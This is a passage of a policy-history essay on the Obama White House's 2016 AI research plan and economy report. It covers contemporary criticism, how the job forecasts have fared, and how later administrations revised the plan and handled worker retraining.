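The first criticism came on the day of publication from Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. He liked most of the proposals but thought the White House had taken fears about jobs and inequality too seriously. In a statement published in *The White House Gets It Half Right on Artificial Intelligence* (New, 2016), he said it was wrong to suggest that AI would destroy jobs faster than the economy could cope. But the White House had raised this only as a speculative possibility. On inequality, Castro offered no evidence against the research on computers and wages that the economists cited.

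The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* criticized the CEA's percentages, calling Frey and Osborne's work speculative and predicting that most jobs would change rather than vanish. This objection is stronger, and close to the one Arntz and colleagues had made. The White House had partly answered it by also reporting Arntz and colleagues' 9% estimate, but it still used Frey and Osborne's probabilities for the wage bands without a similar correction.

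Others found the economy report too timid. The Register's *White House report cautiously optimistic about job-killing AI* (2016) mocked it for avoiding the central question of whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The emptywheel blog post *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016) complained of "weak wording and plenty of caveats" and pointed out that the economists gave no estimate of new jobs. It also accused them of burying the bad news in the box about the end of work. This last criticism is only partly fair, since the superstar case also appears in the executive summary.

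The White House had admitted that the evidence did not allow specific predictions, and a confident forecast of total employment would have been of little use. But it could have set out a few scenarios with numbers. The report gave readers a figure for the driving jobs at risk but nothing to compare it with.

### The forecasts ten years on

The forecast that low-paid workers would be the most exposed to automation has not held up well. The AI that spread in the 2020s was good at writing, programming and analysis, which are mostly the work of better-paid people. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could at least halve the time they take. Higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed. AI can help exposed workers as well as replace them, but the pattern is close to the reverse of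 the one the CEA forecast across wage bands.

The assumptions about creative work have also held up poorly. Frey and Osborne considered scientists and engineers fairly safe from automation because their work demands originality, and gave mathematicians as an example. AI systems now prove new theorems and write large amounts of software. The White House economists' remarks about tools that replace expensive specialists were more accurate than their main forecast.

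AI may already be reducing the employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records from the years after ChatGPT's release. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar drop. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the decline.

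Drivers, by contrast, have mostly kept their jobs so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2023, about a fifth more than in the CEA's table. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but driverless trucks are still rare. The CEA was right to warn that adoption could take decades.

The White House was also right not to predict mass unemployment in the first decade. The American unemployment rate stayed below 5% throughout 2025, as it was when the economy report came out. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. Even several times that number would be small beside the millions of jobs American businesses lose in a typical quarter. However, employers' explanations are not fully reliable, and the count leaves out companies that stop hiring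 junior workers without laying anyone off.

The boldest forecast was in the covering letter, where the five officials thought it unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Halfway through that period, AI can do many kinds of expert work, though it is less dependable on open-ended tasks and robots still struggle with much physical work. Many people in the field now expect human-level AI before 2036, while others expect it later. The officials may yet be proved right, but "unlikely" now looks overconfident. They also planned very little for being wrong. The White House gave one paragraph to the possibility of job losses far beyond anything in economic history, and suggested that policymakers might then explore job creation, more training and a stronger safety net.

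## What the Trump and Biden administrations kept, changed and dropped

The Trump administration revised the research plan in 2019, the Biden administration revised it in 2023, and the second Trump administration began work on a replacement in 2025. No administration published a new edition of the economy report. Later officials returned to its subjects and sometimes to its remedies, but this is weaker evidence of influence than the research plan's revisions, because the Obama White House had taken many of the report's proposals from existing policy debates.

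### The 2019 and 2023 editions of the research plan

In August 2018 the Trump administration asked a Select Committee on AI, made up of the heads of the main research agencies, to update the plan. NITRD invited public comments the next month and received nearly 50. According to the National Science and Technology Council, nobody called for dropping any of the seven strategies, though many of the replies came from researchers and their organisations, who were likely to support the plan. The council kept all seven and added an eighth, on partnerships with companies, universities and foreign allies.

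The 2019 edition consists largely of the 2016 text. The council put its new material in shaded boxes at the start of each strategy and reprinted the original below, warning that some details might be out of date. More importantly, Trump issued an executive order in February 2019 directing agencies to treat AI as a priority when planning their research budgets. Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny's task force had only been able to recommend priorities. The order still let each agency decide how much to spend, and it reserved no money for safety.

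The National Science and Technology Council made one small edit about jobs, replacing a prediction with a research goal. In its 2016 summary, the Council predicted that most AI systems would collaborate with people "rather than replace" them. In the 2019 summary, it asked instead for research on systems that "complement and augment human capabilities".

Biden's officials rewrote much more of the plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international cooperation in research. Strategy 1 now called for "fundamental and responsible" research, including ways to measure the risks of generative AI. Under Strategy 3, officials asked for research on making AI affordable, so that less wealthy hospitals could benefit too.

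Several civil servants worked on more than one edition. Faisal D'Souza of NITRD was technical coordinator of the 2016 task force, helped write the 2023 update and was the contact in 2025 for public comments on its replacement. Nikunj Oza of NASA, Craig Schlenoff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and David Kuehn of the Transportation Department contributed in both 2016 and 2023.

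There was also continuity among senior officials. Michael Kratsios signed the covering letter of the 2019 update as a White House technology adviser and became director of OSTP in March 2025, putting him in charge of the replacement. Parker worked at OSTP when it issued the 2019 update and returned in 2025 as principal deputy director.

### Long-term safety in the three editions

| Edition | Strategies | Wording on long-term risk | Research requested |
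|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Obama) | 7 | "recursive self-improvement" | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, and values that resist self-modification |
| 2019 (Trump) | 8 | The same passage | The same four subjects, and methods of containment that keep up with AI's capabilities |
| 2023 (Biden) | 9 | "existential risk" | "Additional research", with no methods named |

The first Trump administration kept the 2016 passage on self-modifying systems and value alignment, and its footnote citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In a new box above the passage, the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that researchers had found many new ways for AI systems to fail, but that technical solutions "remain elusive". It asked for better methods to evaluate and contain AI, and for measures of safety that policymakers and the public could understand.

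The same box lists new federal research. In December 2018 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which Matheny had led, announced two programmes on the security of AI systems. DARPA followed in February 2019 with a programme to protect AI from deception. These programmes are good evidence that agencies were funding the part of Strategy 4 about attacks, but none of the three was about value alignment.

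Biden's 2023 edition dropped the heading on value alignment and the four lines of research. In their place, the National Science and Technology Council warned of "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". It also mentioned the danger of relying on AI throughout daily life, and "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task. The council was franker about the danger than Obama's edition had been, but it gave researchers fewer specific problems to work on, saying only that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

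It was also odd to call specification gaming a long-term risk. The 2016 task force had listed a very similar problem, goal misspecification, among the ordinary difficulties of making AI safe, and by 2023 researchers had recorded many examples in working systems.

Other parts of Strategy 4 kept some of the older concern. The council asked for mathematical methods of verifying AI software and for "metrics for goal alignment", which it placed under security. It also wanted research on red teaming, in which trusted testers act as attackers. In 2016 the council had said that people need assurance that a system is safe before it is widely used, but by 2023 it was asking what level of testing would be sufficient.

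### What became of the two recommendations

The government largely followed the plan's first recommendation, to develop a framework for coordinating research. In the 2019 edition, the National Science and Technology Council presented three groups as that framework. The Select Committee sets direction, and the machine learning subcommittee that Ed Felten and Michael Garris had chaired in 2016 carries out its decisions. A new NITRD working group brings together the people who run research programmes and reports what agencies spend on AI.

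These committees made the spending easier to see, but they were no substitute for a schedule of work and could not require any agency to fund value learning or confinement.

The second recommendation, a study of the supply of AI researchers, led to less. By 2023 the council had widened the strategy to cover teaching materials, retraining and ways to attract foreign researchers, but it still listed "Describing and Evaluating the AI Workforce" as work to do, which suggests that the study had not been completed.

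NITRD also began publishing progress reports. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* describes agencies' research under the eight strategies, and a second report covers 2020 to 2024. These reports show that agencies have relevant projects, but they are much less useful for judging whether the plan caused any of them, because an agency can list existing research under the plan's headings.

### The National AI Initiative Act

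Congress gave the plan a legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill passed over Trump's veto. The Act requires a committee of federal agencies to produce a strategic plan for AI within two years and update it at least every three years. The plan must set goals, priorities and ways of measuring progress. It must also cover support for research on safety, security, bias and ethics, so a president cannot lawfully omit these subjects. The Act does not specifically require the plan to discuss value alignment or advanced AI.

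The 2023 edition was the first to meet these requirements, about five months late. The National Science and Technology Council proposed to judge agencies by their spending on AI research and education, their joint programmes, and the datasets and test facilities they made available. It also proposed to count the users of a planned national service that would give researchers access to computing power and data. It proposed no measure of how much agencies spend on safety research or whether that research makes AI systems safer, so the gap in the 2016 plan remained.

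### The replacement the second Trump administration has promised

In April 2025 NITRD asked the public how the 2023 plan "can be rewritten" to keep the United States dominant in AI. The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed many possible priorities for the next three to five years, including new kinds of hardware, AI for scientific discovery, and standards, security and reliability. The list did not name ethics, value alignment or safety.

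The economic case for federal research had hardly changed, even though the notice was meant to break with the previous administration. The new plan was to pay "particular attention on areas that industry is unlikely to address", a phrase carried over from the 2016 plan.

Safety research returned under other names three months later, in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July. The administration promised a new research plan led by OSTP and wanted it to prioritise interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (the ability to withstand attacks and unexpected conditions). It also proposed a DARPA programme on these subjects, in partnership with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models.

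These subjects overlap with the 2016 plan's passages on explainability, confinement and adversarial attacks. The proposal is more practical than the 2023 paragraph on existential risk because it names agencies to do the work. The reasons behind the proposal are different, though. The administration worried that people cannot safely rely on unpredictable systems in defence and national security, and it said nothing comparable about getting an AI system to learn what people value.

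CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, cautioned that the action plan's main ideas were only proposals. The promised research plan, which the action plan assigned to OSTP, is an example. In August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web article *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, which is almost certainly the research plan. It cannot be the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), the subject of the article, because OSTP had just published that strategy to meet a different legal requirement.

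OSTP does not appear to have published a new edition of the research plan by early December 2026, so Biden's 2023 edition remains the latest. The legal deadline passed in May, counting three years from that edition. The government had asked for help rewriting the plan more than a year and a half earlier.

### The first Trump administration and the economy report

The first prominent response to the economy report's concerns came on 24 March 2017, when Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told Axios that AI taking over American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not on the administration's "radar screen". That same month, Terah Lyons wondered whether automation was a priority for the new government. Mnuchin later explained that he had been thinking of robots like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and agreed that workers needed to prepare for technology such as self-driving cars. He was still much less concerned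 than the Obama economists, who had expected changes within a decade or two.

The administration's position had shifted by July 2018, when Trump cited automation and AI as reasons people needed new skills in an executive order creating the National Council for the American Worker. The White House also persuaded companies to pledge training places, the kind of business action Lyons had recommended. But it relied on employers much more than the economy report had proposed, and its 2018 budget proposed cutting the main federal training grants by about 40%. Congress rejected most of the cut.

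### Labour studies under Biden

In December 2022, the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the European Commission published a joint study of AI and work. They stressed that AI could take over non-routine tasks that earlier automation had mostly not affected, including those of educated workers. This partly departed from the CEA's 2016 forecast that low-paid jobs were the most exposed. The study came out within a week of ChatGPT's release, too early to draw on people's experience with chatbots. They also examined recruitment and warehouses, where AI may change how employers choose and supervise people without removing their jobs.

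The National Science and Technology Council cited this study in the 2023 edition of the research plan when calling for more research on how AI affects safety and well-being at work.

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI with a section on workers. He directed the CEA to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Labor Department to examine whether unemployment insurance and training programmes could help people who lost their jobs to it. Both were among the main subjects of the economy report. The order also required the Labor Department to write principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and the monitoring of staff, which it published as voluntary guidance in 2024.

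Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The studies remained available, but agencies no longer had a presidential instruction to build on them.

The CEA's 2024 analysis came closest to repeating the economy report's calculations. Its economists again used the Labor Department's occupational ratings to find jobs in which AI could do many of the important tasks. They then separated the jobs that require complex versions of those tasks from the jobs that require simple ones, on the theory that AI would help workers in the complex jobs and replace those in the simple ones. About one worker in ten was in a highly exposed job with simple tasks. These workers tended to earn less, so the economists thought AI might be skill-biased, as their predecessors had in 2016.

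That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that complexity protects people. The assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but AI systems have since learned to complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The analysis resembles the 2016 one in method and result, and it has the same weakness, because both judged who would be safe by the limits of the technology at the time.

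In the 2020 Act, Congress had also commissioned a study of AI and the workforce. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it in November 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose book was the source of the Obama economists' idea of superstar-biased change, co-chaired the committee. The committee avoided settling on one forecast and called for better data on how AI was changing jobs.

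### Wage insurance, unemployment benefits and training

Congress never adopted the general wage insurance that the Obama White House proposed. In 2016 a small version already existed for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, but Congress let it lapse for new applicants in July 2022.

There is a good case that this was a mistake. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the small programme's age limit. They found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the extra taxes and lower unemployment payments roughly covered the programme's cost. Their results come from older workers hurt by trade, so younger people displaced by AI might respond differently.

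Congress greatly expanded unemployment insurance in 2020 because of the pandemic, not automation. It lengthened benefits, raised weekly payments and covered self-employed people, but these measures ended in September 2021. Congress did not make the 26-week minimum permanent, and some states shortened benefits. Iowa, for instance, cut its maximum from 26 weeks to 16 in 2022.

The sixfold increase in training money did not happen either. Biden proposed $100 billion for workforce programmes in 2021, but Congress did not pass it. The main federal programme still costs about $3 billion a year, which is less than in 2016 after adjusting for inflation. A federal judge in Texas struck down the Obama overtime rule in 2017, and another struck down a similar Biden rule in 2024.

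### Worker measures since 2025

The second Trump administration accepts that AI may displace workers and responds mainly with training. Its action plan proposed rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and a Labor Department research hub to study the effects. The administration also wanted employers to be able to pay for AI training without adding to workers' taxable income. The plan contains no wage insurance or extension of unemployment benefits.

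Some of the training measures have gone ahead. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Labor Department has published guidance on teaching people to use AI, opened a website for AI apprenticeships and announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining. The grants would train about 8,300 people at the $6,000 a person that the Obama White House assumed, or fewer than 3,000 at the $17,000 a person that the existing programme spent. The economy report had proposed places for another 2.5 million people every year.

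A July 2025 tax and spending law may reach more workers. It opened Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from low-income families, to job-training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. But the administration's 2026 budget proposed merging many training programmes and cutting their combined funding by about $1.6 billion.

The administrations agreed most clearly on apprenticeships. Obama's economists wanted more of them, and in April 2025 Trump set a goal of a million new apprentices a year. But politicians of both parties had supported apprenticeships long before 2016, so Trump's officials may not have taken the idea from the economy report.

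As of late August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven of the action plan's 103 recommendations as complete and 54 as partly carried out. It gave agencies credit mainly for publishing guidance and announcing programmes, and found much less evidence that they had trained workers.
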